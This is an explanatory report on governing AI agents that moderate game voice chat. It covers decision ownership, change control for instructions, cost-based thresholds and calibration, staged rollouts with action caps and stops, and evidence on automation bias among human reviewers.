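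The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that AI agents complicate assignments of responsibility based on "static workflows". An agent that plans its own steps might start blocking a muted player's party invitations because one of its tools allows it, and no row of the chart would cover that. IMDA suggests refusing by default any new kind of action for which the company has no approval policy, so a gap in the chart would lead to a delay instead of a penalty.

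### A chart for an agent that polices voice chat

Neumann and colleagues see no way for a language model to answer for its mistakes, so they would let models only assist or supplement human decisions. Voice chat produces too much content for people to decide every case, so that rule would end most voice moderation. The nearest substitute is to name an accountable person for every decision that shapes what the agent does.

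The chart below is a proposal for a game company in which the safety team runs the agent and a separate risk team limits and measures it.

| Decision | Accountable owner | Does the work | Consulted first | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the rule | Safety policy lead | Policy writers | Legal, moderators, game designers | Players, support |
| Model instructions | Safety policy lead | A policy writer and an engineer | Moderators in each language | Risk, support |
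| Choice of model | Head of trust and safety | Engineers | Policy, legal, risk | Product, support |
| Threshold | Head of trust and safety | Data scientists | Policy, product, risk | Support |
| Penalties the agent may impose alone | Head of risk | Risk analysts | Safety, legal, product | Engineering, support |
| Launch | Executive producer of the game | Product managers and engineers | Safety, legal, risk, support | Players |
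| Whether a later change is minor or major | Head of risk | Engineers, who run the tests | Owner of the item that changes | Safety, product, support |
| Emergency stop | Operations manager on duty | Engineer on call | Nobody | Safety, risk, product, legal |
| Override in a single case | Moderation manager | Senior moderators | Policy, if the rule is unclear | The player |
| Reinstatement | Head of player support | Appeals staff, engineers | Safety; legal for mass cases | The players, risk |
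| Reports to police or regulators | General counsel | Investigators and lawyers | Head of trust and safety | Chief executive |

The safety policy lead owns both the rule and the instructions because any gap between them is in effect an unpublished rule. Palla and colleagues worry that policy writers will simplify rules to suit what models handle well. Having one owner for both won't prevent that, but it means somebody knows when it happens. Engineers seldom have training in policy, but one still has to help with the drafting because policy writers seldom know how a model reacts to phrasing.

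The head of trust and safety chooses the model because changing it can alter every outcome at once. Engineers run the comparison, but if the choice were theirs, they might reasonably pick the cheapest model that passed. The same person should set the threshold because the right value depends on the model. A score of 0.9 from one model may mean something different from 0.9 from another, so keeping the old threshold after changing the model can change which cases lead to enforcement.

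The head of risk limits the agent's penalties because a safety team that gets blamed for abuse will tend to want stronger penalties. In the chart, the head of risk also decides how much scrutiny a change needs. This avoids the arrangement at Meta, where the sorting of product changes into low and high risk starts with answers from the team that wants to launch.

The executive producer decides when to launch the agent, despite the earlier argument for safety-led control. The producer answers for the whole game, including the support queue, and may know a reason to wait that the safety team doesn't, such as a large update due on the same day. If the head of trust and safety made that decision, the person who built the agent would also approve it. The producer can delay a launch for any reason but can't go ahead until the head of risk confirms that the agent has passed its tests.

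Whoever is on duty decides whether to stop the agent in an emergency. Call of Duty's published figures work out at about 28 enforcement actions a minute, so a faulty agent working at that rate would take more than 800 actions in the half hour it might take to wake an executive. Abuse continues while the agent is stopped, so the duty manager needs a fallback, such as an older classifier that only issues warnings. The head of trust and safety decides when to restart the agent.

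The moderation manager owns single-case overrides so that a famous streamer or a friend of the chief executive can't get one faster than anyone else. Player support owns reinstatement because the team that imposed a penalty shouldn't also judge the complaint. The general counsel owns reports to outside bodies because the law requires some of them and privacy law restricts others, and a mistaken report to the police can hurt someone far more than a ban. Investigators need advance written permission to report an immediate threat to life outside working hours, so that they don't have to wait for the general counsel's approval.

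### Who may change the instructions

IMDA recommends sorting changes by risk. Minor changes, such as "prompt refinements", get a lighter review, while a new model or greater autonomy may call for a full one. This is sensible for an agent that drafts reports, but the Spotify results suggest that the type of edit is a poor guide to its effect when an agent punishes people. Yet Palla and colleagues also point out that documenting every small change in full would create needless work.

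A company can avoid both problems by measuring what each edit does. In the voice chat example, engineers would first run the current instructions twice on 10,000 recorded clips that moderators have already labelled, because a model can respond differently to the same clip. They would then run the new instructions on those clips and count how many verdicts change. If 20 verdicts differ between the first two runs, 25 changes under the new instructions would mean the edit had almost no effect, while 300 would mean it had altered the rule.

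| Changed verdicts per 10,000 clips, beyond normal variation | Who signs |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 | Safety policy lead |
| 21 to 100 | Head of trust and safety |
| More than 100, or any change of model or language | Head of trust and safety, after the head of risk confirms the tests |

These limits are invented, and a company would base its own on the number of clips its agent judges. If the agent judges 200,000 clips a day, a change that alters 100 verdicts in 10,000 would alter 2,000 a day.

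The count shows the size of a change but not whether it is an improvement, so the new version should also pass a fixed set of difficult cases. Palla and colleagues recommend building libraries of these. A library for voice chat might include jokes between friends, reclaimed slurs and players repeating an insult to report it, in every language the game supports. If the new version fails a case the old one passed, its author has to explain why before anyone signs.

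Only a few policy writers and engineers should be able to edit the agent's instructions, and the software should prevent anyone from deploying their own draft. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a record of every version with the reason for each change. With this record, an investigator could see which version the agent was using at the time of a disputed ban, and engineers could restore the previous version within minutes.

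Some limits shouldn't depend on an agent's instructions. IMDA advises companies to withhold a tool from an agent instead of telling the agent not to use it. If engineers never connect the voice chat agent to the permanent ban function, no one can cause a permanent ban by editing its instructions, so the head of risk's limit holds.

A vendor can also change the model while the company's instructions stay the same. PwC's *AI agents as workforce counterparts* (2026) lists this among the risks that customers may not detect immediately. One inexpensive precaution is to run the same thousand clips every night with unchanged instructions. If the verdicts suddenly change, the engineers know to ask the vendor about the model.

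Urgent edits need a faster route. When a new abusive phrase spreads on a Friday night, the policy writer on duty could add it after a short test. The edit would expire after 72 hours unless it passed the full test.

### Product, legal and safety disagree before a tournament

Suppose the game is about to hold a tournament qualifying weekend that is open to everyone. The agent can currently mute a player until the end of a match. A person must approve any longer penalty, and approval takes six hours on average at weekends. The executive producer wants the agent to suspend abusive players for the whole weekend without approval, so that they are gone before the next match. The general counsel objects that a wrongly suspended player would miss the qualifiers and that an appeal could not undo this. The head of trust and safety fears that harassment will continue during the wait for approval.

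Data scientists expect the agent to pick out 1,000 players for suspension, 50 of them innocent. Reviewers would clear 40 of the 50. For simplicity, we assume they would approve all the other suspensions.

| Plan | Innocent players suspended | The 950 abusive players |
|---|---|---|
| The agent suspends at once | 50 | Out of the game immediately |
| A person approves each suspension | 10 | Back in voice chat from the next match, for six hours on average |
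| The agent mutes at once, and a person decides on suspension | 10, while another 40 are muted for about six hours | Still playing, but silent |

The estimate of 50 may be too low. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets that the best trained classifiers scored as most hateful. On average, 38% of them were merely offensive, meaning profane or aggressive without attacking a protected group. Voice chat differs from tweets, but players under pressure swear a lot, and error rates from an ordinary week may not hold for this one.

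The head of risk owns this decision on the chart because it changes what the agent may do on its own. But three senior colleagues disagree, and the tournament starts on Friday. The company could have agreed on any of three ways to settle such a dispute.

A tie-break rule could say that if the teams haven't agreed by noon on Wednesday, the company adopts the workable plan whose mistakes are easiest to undo. That would be the long mute, which stops abusive speech. An innocent player would lose a few hours of voice chat rather than a place in the tournament. The rule produces a decision in time without involving the chief executive. But anyone who prefers the mute can get it by refusing to agree before the deadline. Giving a named executive the last word would prevent this, but the result would then depend on that executive.

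A veto would let the general counsel block any automated penalty that causes a loss the company can't restore. The counsel would use it against the producer's plan, so the existing arrangement would continue and abusive players would return to voice chat in the next match. The veto would prevent 40 wrongful suspensions but do nothing about the harassment, and other staff would have to read the players' reports on Saturday night. A company that grants a veto should list the grounds for it, require written reasons within a day and allow the chief executive to overrule it.

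A time-limited exception would allow part of the producer's plan. From Friday evening to Sunday midnight, the agent could suspend players for up to two hours while a person reviews the case, but only for explicit real-life threats and slurs aimed at someone. If 300 of the 1,000 cases qualify and six of those are mistakes, six innocent players would each be suspended for up to two hours. At six minutes per case, the reviews would take 30 hours of work across the weekend.

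The exception also needs a condition for ending early. The duty manager might cancel it if reviewers find five or more mistakes among the first 100 suspensions. This rule would cancel the exception about 5% of the time if the true error rate is an acceptable 2%, and about 98% of the time if it is 10%. The software should end the permission automatically, because people can easily renew a temporary power without thinking when it causes no visible trouble. The producer should have to show the results from this tournament before using the exception at the next one.

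The tie-break rule is the best default because it always produces an answer. Vetoes suit a short list of serious matters, such as unlawful penalties and irreparable losses. Exceptions are useful for untested plans that might be right. In this case, the company could use the long mute for most players and the exception for the worst abuse, which would give all three executives most of what they wanted.

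### What Singapore and others recommend

Singapore's framework is the most detailed public guidance on agents in these sources. The government launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) called it the first of its kind. IMDA revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

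IMDA illustrates how a company might divide responsibility among four groups. Senior leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the route for escalating problems. Product teams, including engineers, design, test and monitor the agent. Cybersecurity teams set basic protections and try to break the agent. Users, mainly employees who work with the agent's output, follow the company's policies and report faults.

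The illustration does not include legal or trust and safety teams. A game company that copied it would have its product team both build the enforcement agent and judge how well it worked. IMDA acknowledges that companies are structured differently, and elsewhere it asks them to provide a human contact for people who are unhappy with an agent's decision. Still, its division of responsibilities suits agents that help employees better than agents that punish customers.

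In an example from the same guidance, PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports and divides responsibility among four roles. A use case owner is accountable for whether the application is appropriate. A technology risk team advises on controls. A development team called the AI Factory writes the instructions and chooses the model, and subject specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it. Developers can safely write the instructions because an expert reads every result. The same arrangement in voice chat would let developers set policy, because nobody reviews the audio behind every mute.

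Other public rules give less guidance on teams. Neumann and colleagues examine an American executive order on AI in federal government and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both of which treat a model's instructions as something for authorities to govern. The order is aimed at federal purchasing and the code at model developers, so neither helps a game company decide who should write its model's instructions. Ofcom's code on illegal content is more relevant because it calls for a named accountable person, but it doesn't set out who should make each decision behind an automated ban.

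Consultancies have proposed their own models, but they also sell the help needed to carry them out. Deloitte's *From AI autonomy to accountable action*, which comes from the firm's legal practice, recommends that a company's lawyers join every agent project at the start and help decide which actions need approval, who can override the agent and how to stop it. Lawyers should be involved before launch, but they can do all this without leading the work.

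PwC, which sells consulting, proposes that each agent have its own verified identity, a defined role and limited permissions, with access that matches the seniority of the employee it serves. Matching access this way suits a personal assistant better than an enforcement agent. A moderator might mute players a few hundred times a day, while an agent with the same permission could do it 40,000 times, so the agent also needs a limit on how many actions it takes. PwC would bar agents from disciplining or dismissing employees on their own, but it asks only for more human oversight of actions that affect customers. Neither firm offers evidence that companies using its model make fewer mistakes.

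## How much may an AI system do without a person's approval?

An AI system may be good enough to mute a player for ten minutes but not nearly good enough to ban one for life. Whoever sets the system's limits therefore has to decide for each penalty how much it may do without a person's approval.

### Six criteria for acting alone

| Criterion | Favours letting the system act | Favours asking a person |
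|---|---|---|
| Severity | A mute until the match ends | A permanent or hardware ban |
| Reversibility | The company can give back everything the player lost | The player misses a tournament or loses income |
| Urgency | The harm happens within seconds | Little more will happen before tomorrow |
| Clarity of the rule | Trained reviewers nearly always agree | Reviewers split over jokes and context |
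| Number affected | One account at a time | Thousands of accounts at once |
| Measured accuracy | Tested on this game, language and penalty | Known only from a vendor's average |

Severe penalties are often hard to reverse, but mild ones can be too. A two-hour suspension is mild on most days, but it can't be undone if it falls during a qualifying match. A company also can't assume that a severe penalty will follow a long record of offences that people have already reviewed. Riot Games tells players that a serious enough first offence can bring a permanent suspension.

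Roblox tests whether a rule is clear by having several people label the same examples. If they agree at least 80% of the time, Roblox concludes that its moderators can apply the rule consistently. Below 80%, the policy or the training may be confusing. The 80% threshold seems a sensible minimum for warnings, but it is low for bans. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) recommends starting with high-volume work under well-defined rules, and says autonomy "may be premature" where decisions depend on context and changing social norms. This caution is somewhat more credible because PwC sells this kind of automation.

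Urgency justifies acting quickly, but it rarely justifies a heavy penalty. A mute silences an abusive player as fast as a ban does.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the system estimates a probability $p$ that a player broke the rule. Let $F$ be the cost of a wrongful action and $M$ the cost of a missed violation. Acting is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)F$. Leaving the player alone is a mistake with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $pM$. The system should act when acting costs less:

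$$(1-p)F < pM \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out the general version for any yes-or-no decision, whether or not the costs are in money. In one example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because paying out on a fraud would cost much more than refusing a legitimate payment.

If the harm of missing an abusive player, $M$, is 1 and wrongly muting a player is four times as bad, the threshold for muting is 4/(4+1), or 0.80. If a wrongful permanent ban is 99 times as bad as a miss, the threshold for banning is 99/(99+1), or 0.99. When the probability that a player is abusive is 0.90, the expected harm is 0.4 from muting and 0.9 from doing nothing, so the system should mute. Permanently banning the player on the same evidence would have an expected harm of 9.9.

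The calculation also works in reverse, since any threshold $t$ implies $F/M = t/(1-t)$. A team that picks 0.95 because it sounds strict is treating a wrongful action as 19 times as bad as a miss, perhaps without having discussed that ratio.

The threshold applies to the weakest case the system acts on, so the average action should be more reliable than the threshold requires. Facebook's overall precision of about 91% would be plausible for a threshold of 0.80 but far too low for one of 0.99.

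### When a person can check first

Many companies can also send the case to a moderator. Suppose the moderator is always right and each review costs 0.1 on the same scale. Automatic action is then worthwhile only when $(1-p)F$ is below 0.1, or equivalently when $p$ is above $1-0.1/F$. This threshold is 0.975 for the mute and about 0.999 for the ban. Leaving a case alone is better than reviewing it when $p$ is below 0.10, and the moderator reviews the cases in between.

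A cheap and perfect reviewer therefore raises the threshold for an automatic mute from 0.80 to 0.975. Companies also automate decisions at the lower end, where a violation is unlikely. In 2025 Meta was using language models to take posts out of its review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rules. Wrongly clearing a post attracts less attention because the person who posted it has no reason to complain.

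Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly confirm one innocent case in ten and wrongly clear one real violation in ten, whatever the score.

| Penalty and reviewer | Leave alone below | Act automatically above |
|---|---|---|
| Mute, perfect reviewer | 0.10 | 0.975 |
| Mute, reviewer wrong one time in ten | 0.38 | 0.946 |
| Ban, perfect reviewer | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| Ban, reviewer wrong one time in ten | 0.93 | 0.998 |

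The automatic thresholds fall a little, because review is now worth less. The threshold for sending a possible ban to review changes more. If a player is as likely to be innocent as guilty, sending the case to this reviewer has an expected loss of about 5.1, almost all of it from the risk of a wrongful ban, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.5. Sending more doubtful ban cases to people is therefore not necessarily safer. Requiring two reviewers to agree would lower the probability of guilt above which review is better than doing nothing from 0.93 to about 0.66, provided the reviewers didn't make the same mistakes.

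The best argument for automating mutes in voice chat is that harm continues while a case waits for review. If half the harm from an abusive player happens before the perfect reviewer described earlier reaches the case, the threshold for an automatic mute falls from 0.975 to about 0.87. If all the harm happens first, as it may when a match lasts half an hour and the queue lasts six hours, review prevents none of it and the threshold goes back to 0.80.

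### Scores that don't mean what they appear to

All these numbers are valid only if $p$ is a real probability, which means the model must be calibrated. For example, nine in ten of the cases it scores at 0.9 should be violations. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, a company can use the formula's threshold directly only if its model is calibrated and its data are representative and plentiful.

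Many models fail this condition. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a very cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments that human raters had already judged. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of raters had called it toxic. A system that acted on the score would mute the commenter. If the true probability were 0.49, muting would do about four times as much expected harm as doing nothing (2.04 versus 0.49). Yadav cautions that a 49% share of raters reflects a disagreement about values and is not quite the same as a 49% chance of guilt.

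Rescaling a model's confidence scores can partly correct overconfidence. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose open models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and all six were overconfident. Hu converted each score to log-odds and divided it by a fixed number for each model, fitted on labelled examples. That number ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so a stated confidence of 0.99 would become about 0.85 for one model and 0.62 for another. Rescaling cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. These were small models, and newer ones may need less correction, but a company can find out only by testing them.

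The correction doesn't change which cases the model is most confident about, so it can't help reviewers find the mistakes. Hu simulated sending people the half of the cases that the model was least confident about. For one model, the error rate on the remaining half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% across all cases. For another, it was 24.7% on the remaining half, because that model was often wrong even when it was confident.

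Calibration can also fail when a team uses a good model in a new setting. Suppose a model is calibrated on test data in which half the clips are violations, and it scores a clip at 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1 that the clip is a violation. In the actual game only one clip in a hundred is a violation, so the starting odds are 99 times lower. The correct odds for that clip are therefore 1 to 1, an even chance that it is innocent. Elkan proved the general formula for this conversion, which assumes that violations look the same in both settings and that innocent clips do too.

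A threshold of 0.999 is especially hard to verify. Even if testers found no mistakes, they would need about 3,000 cases to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a thousand. The people labelling the cases would have to be even more accurate, and Roblox accepts 80% agreement among its labellers. For insults and threats, a company can't realistically show that its AI is reliable enough to ban people permanently on its own, unless it considers a wrongful ban much less harmful than the 0.999 threshold implies. The case for automatic bans is stronger when the evidence needs little interpretation, such as a known cheating program running on the player's computer.

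Yadav also found that the model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying comments that divided the raters. Sarcastic or coded comments that the raters disagreed about often had high confidence scores. Asking the model several narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, and counting the borderline answers worked much better, but this advantage disappeared on hate speech data from a different platform. A company that wants people to judge reclaimed slurs should probably send them every such case, whatever the score.

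### Choosing the costs is a policy decision

The formula calculates a threshold from how bad each kind of error is, but someone has to make that judgment. Yadav calls the threshold "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant". Yadav's main example treats a missed violation as five times as bad as a wrongful removal, which gives a threshold of 0.17. At that threshold, the system removes some comments that are probably innocent. The same formula gives 0.80 in the mute example above. A service for young children might defend a threshold of 0.17, while a news forum might defend 0.80.

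In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before removing content. He called this a trade-off in which "we're going to catch less bad stuff", as quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*. Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024, excluding its action against mass spam, might have been mistakes. It raised its thresholds, switched off some error-prone systems until it could improve them, and required several layers of review for some removals.

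How much harm the change did is disputed. Meta reported that violations stayed about as common as before in most categories. Bullying rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose to about 0.09%, which Meta acknowledged was partly due to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covers a report that counted 1,800 violent comments aimed at American lawmakers before the change and 7,600 after it. A before-and-after count can't separate the effect of Meta's decision from that of an angrier political year. It does show that the two kinds of mistake harm different people, since the lawmakers bear $M$ and the users who lose their posts bear $F$.

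When a company decides which costs to count, it can also leave out harm to users entirely. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Zefr, designed a system that decides when a moderation model should hand a case to a person. They set the cost of a mistake at the business the company would lose when customers left because of it, which made a human review cost 64% as much as a mistake. If reviewers are always right, review is then worth its cost only when the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. A game company using this measure would count no cost for wrongly banning a player who kept buying its other games.

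The printed formula also seems to contain an error. It counts each mistake that gets through as a loss and each mistake a reviewer catches as a gain, which counts the same loss twice. Under that formula, review is worthwhile once the model is 32% likely to be wrong. Elkan warned about this error, in which some costs in a table are measured from a different baseline than others. Finance staff may be better than machine-learning engineers at spotting it.

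Human review may narrow a disagreement between teams about $F$ and $M$. Suppose the safety team considers a wrongful mute as bad as a miss, while player support considers it nine times as bad. Without reviewers, their thresholds for muting are 0.50 and 0.90, and they disagree about every case in between. With a perfect reviewer at a cost of 0.1, both teams want a person to decide every case from 0.10 to 0.90. They disagree only about cases between 0.90 and 0.989, which safety would mute automatically and support would send for review. The teams can pull fifty of those cases and listen to them together. Asking each team how many abusive players it would leave unmuted to spare one innocent player also helps, because few people have an opinion about what $F$ should be.

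### From silent running to acting alone

Even a well-chosen threshold is based on test data, and players' actual behavior differs from the behavior in that data. A careful company therefore expands an AI system's powers in steps.

In a **silent run**, the system records what it would have done while moderators decide the same cases without seeing its verdicts. PwC suggests running more than 1,000 cases this way, then setting the thresholds, then expanding in waves. Cases just above the planned threshold are the most informative. If only 130 of the 200 cases scored between 0.80 and 0.85 turn out to be violations, the scores in that range are too high, even if overall accuracy is high. A thousand cases may be enough to decide whether the system can issue mutes without approval, but they are too few to decide this for bans.

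**Limited launch.** More than a decade ago, Riot introduced an automated system in League of Legends that could punish chat harassment with bans ranging from two weeks to permanent. It started in North America, and staff vetted the first few thousand cases, according to PC Gamer's *League of Legends introduces automated 'player reform' system*. Riot had earlier tested instant bans for extreme abuse for 24 hours, combining machine learning with manual review, according to MCV's *Riot tests instant, permanent bans for toxic League of Legends players*.

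Activision's *Call of Duty Takes Aim at Voice Chat Toxicity* (2023) describes a slower launch. Voice moderation began in North America, in English, on 30 August 2023. On 10 November it expanded to the rest of the world except the Asia-Pacific region and added Spanish and Portuguese. Ten weeks of moderating English can't show how well a system recognizes insults in Portuguese, so each new language needs its own trial period in which the system's decisions aren't enforced.

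A cap on actions limits how many people an agent can affect in a given period, which a threshold can't do because it applies to one case at a time. If an agent normally suspends 200 accounts a day, a cap of 400 a day and 40 an hour leaves room for a weekend surge in violations. If a faulty update made the agent suspend every account it reviewed, the hourly cap would stop it after 40, even if nobody had noticed the fault. Caps also block legitimate action when hundreds of cheats turn up at once, so the manager on duty needs the power to raise the cap after checking a sample of cases. According to Roblox's *Policies & Procedures Governing Content Moderation*, the company uses throttles and circuit breakers against bots that attack its platform. A company could put similar limits on its own agent.

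Suppose the system is 98% sure that a player deserves a permanent ban, and it can place a temporary hold on the account until a person reviews the case. A hold prevents all the harm a guilty player would do in that time, but it does 4 units of harm to an innocent player, the same as a mute. Without a hold, half the harm from a guilty player happens before the case is reviewed, even if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

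| What the company does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ban the player at once | 1.98 |
| Do nothing | 0.98 |
| Wait for a reviewer | 0.59 |
| Hold the account, then have a person decide | 0.18 |

A temporary hold pending review is almost as fast as an automatic ban and carries a small fraction of the risk. It should expire automatically if nobody reviews the case within, say, 24 hours, because otherwise holds stuck in an overloaded queue become bans in practice. In the EU, even a short suspension can count as a fully automated decision if its effects are serious.

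**Automatic stops.** A fault can show up in the number of actions per hour within minutes, in a reviewed sample within hours, and in appeals within days. A sudden rise in actions may also be a real wave of abuse, so an automatic stop works best if it prevents the agent from acting but lets it keep making recommendations. Meta switched off its error-prone systems in 2025 only after auditing them. Monitoring each system's mistakes as they happened might have revealed the problems sooner.

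**Narrow permissions.** A company can leave the ban function out of an agent's tools, but the tools it does provide also need limits. A mute function might limit mutes to 24 hours, work in only one game and give access to only the last few minutes of audio. The agent should not be able to change its own caps or thresholds.

### What companies reserve for people

Meta says it will deploy its new AI systems once they "consistently perform better than our current methods". It says people will keep "a key role" in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals of disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. This leaves AI free to make the initial decision to disable an account, and "a key role" may not include making the final decision.

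Roblox published a more demanding test in 2025. An AI system must clearly beat people on both precision and recall (the share of real violations it catches) before the company deploys it. People handle appeals, complex investigations, and rare or changing kinds of abuse.

Roblox's moderation policy adds that some enforcement processes are entirely manual, some automated and some mixed, but it doesn't list which penalties fall into each group. Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) counts 2,563,531 measures taken on the company's own initiative, of which 1,813,995 (71%) were solely automated. It also counts 178,933 terminated accounts and nearly two million content removals. There were enough removals to account for every automated measure, so the totals don't show whether software alone closed any accounts that year.

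At least one platform has let an automated system ban an account permanently. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), an entry in the EU's public database, records that Roblox issued such a ban on 9 July for terrorism or violent extremism and marked the decision "Fully automated". The offending material dated from the same day. Missing an extremist could lead to great harm, which lowers the threshold for acting, and the system may have matched a previously identified file. But a temporary hold would have removed the danger just as quickly.

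Having people decide appeals still takes substantial staff time. In 2025, EU users complained to Roblox 2,755,763 times about suspended or terminated accounts, and Roblox fully reversed 295,591 of those decisions. If each complaint took three minutes to review, the work would require about 80 full-time staff for the year.

Activision's 2023 rule separates voice-chat detection from enforcement, but it doesn't require a person to approve enforcement decisions. PC Gamer's *Call of Duty enlists AI to eavesdrop on voice chat* quotes the company as saying that its voice system "only submits reports" and that Activision decides how to enforce the rules. The magazine took this to mean that, in theory, a human would judge each case, but the wording would also allow Activision to enforce the rules with its own software.

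Netflix makes the clearest promise of human judgement in *Games Moderation Appeals*, which says that human moderators review players' behaviour and that the company does not rely "solely on automated systems" to apply sanctions. Netflix bases sanctions on verified violations, not on how many reports a player has received. This would be expensive for a much larger game. Call of Duty takes about 40,000 enforcement actions a day. Spending three minutes on each would require 250 people working eight-hour shifts, and players would wait longer for abuse to stop.

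Other companies are vaguer. Riot publishes its range of penalties and promises that a person will review appeals, but doesn't state in its community rules who or what imposes a penalty. Xbox (2026) extended its proactive AI moderation to 11 more harmful topics so that human moderators could concentrate on "the most nuanced and complex harms". None of these companies gives a threshold in its rules or names a penalty that AI may never impose alone.

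### Is "better than humans on average" enough?

Whether an AI system makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace is a reasonable first test. If it makes fewer of every kind, keeping those people in charge hurts users. But a system can pass even Roblox's stricter version of this test and still do more harm than the people it replaced.

Suppose 1,000 players break a rule. The last two columns use the earlier weights of 1 for a miss, 4 for a wrongful mute and 99 for a wrongful ban.

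| Who enforces | Violators caught | Innocent players punished | Precision | Total cost if the penalty is a mute | Total cost if it is a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People | 500 | 56 | 90% | 724 | 6,044 |
| AI | 900 | 67 | 93% | 368 | 6,733 |

The AI has better precision than the people and catches far more violators. It is clearly better than they are for mutes but worse for bans, where both are much worse than no enforcement at all. A penalty does more good than harm only if its precision is above $F/(F+M)$, which is 80% for the mute and 99% for the ban. Below that threshold, a system that imposes more penalties does more harm. A company should therefore check that each penalty meets its threshold before asking whether AI or people impose it better.

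An average also combines false alarms and missed violations, which affect users very differently. Hu found that one model flagged 85% of harmless items while another missed 54% of harmful ones. Which model had the lowest weighted error depended on how common violations were and how much a miss mattered, so a system that outperforms people in one game may do worse than them in another.

Easy cases also dominate most averages. In VideoGamer's *Roblox's AI listens in, but humans still rule Voice Chat moderation*, Heikinheimo of Roblox's voice safety team says people can still be better at cases close to the decision boundary and at rare ones where the system has little data to learn from. A company that knows this can give those cases to people and the rest to AI, which may work better than using either alone. Comparing AI only with the old all-human process would miss that option. EFF adds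 that automated mistakes often fall disproportionately on journalists, activists and marginalised groups. A reporter could keep losing posts that quote the extremists they investigate even if moderation improves overall.

The main objection to stricter tests is that human moderators never had to pass them and would fail many, and that users keep facing the old error rate while a company waits for a perfect system. This is a good argument for letting an AI system issue mutes and warnings without approval as soon as it is measurably better at them than human moderators. The argument is much weaker for permanent bans, because a temporary hold stops the abuse while a person decides.

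## Do human reviewers, appeals and audits catch the system's mistakes?

Human reviewers, appeals and audits catch some of the system's mistakes, but often fewer than a company would guess from its own figures. Reviewers who see the AI's verdict first tend to agree with it, and appeals cover only the mistakes users contest. Random audits give the best estimate of how often the system is wrong and cost much less than hearing appeals.

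### How people respond to a wrong suggestion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security auditors, divides the resulting errors into errors of commission and omission. A moderator makes an error of commission by approving a mistaken ban because the AI recommended it, and an error of omission by skipping a real threat because the AI didn't flag it.

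The largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

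Training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. Every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

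The experiment closest to moderation tested ordinary users instead of moderators. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a mock social media feed and choose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a short reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. In the two assisted groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

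| What the AI showed | Correct answers when the AI was right | Correct answers when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several laws | 82.0% | 74.0% |

Plausible mistakes, such as confusing incitement with hate speech, misled people more than irrelevant suggestions did. The arguments helped a great deal when the AI was wrong and may have slightly reduced accuracy when it was right, though that reduction could be due to chance. If these estimates are accurate, showing arguments produces more correct answers than showing a single suggestion if the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. The cases a company sends to reviewers are usually doubtful, so the AI may well be wrong that often. The median decision took 3.9 minutes with arguments and 3.4 with a single suggestion when the AI was right.

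Checking a machine's output all day is also duller than diagnosing a patient. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a similar task, checking emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the task's rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors. When participants had to supply the correct figure for each one they rejected, they rejected fewer, but their overall accuracy didn't suffer because they also made fewer needless corrections.

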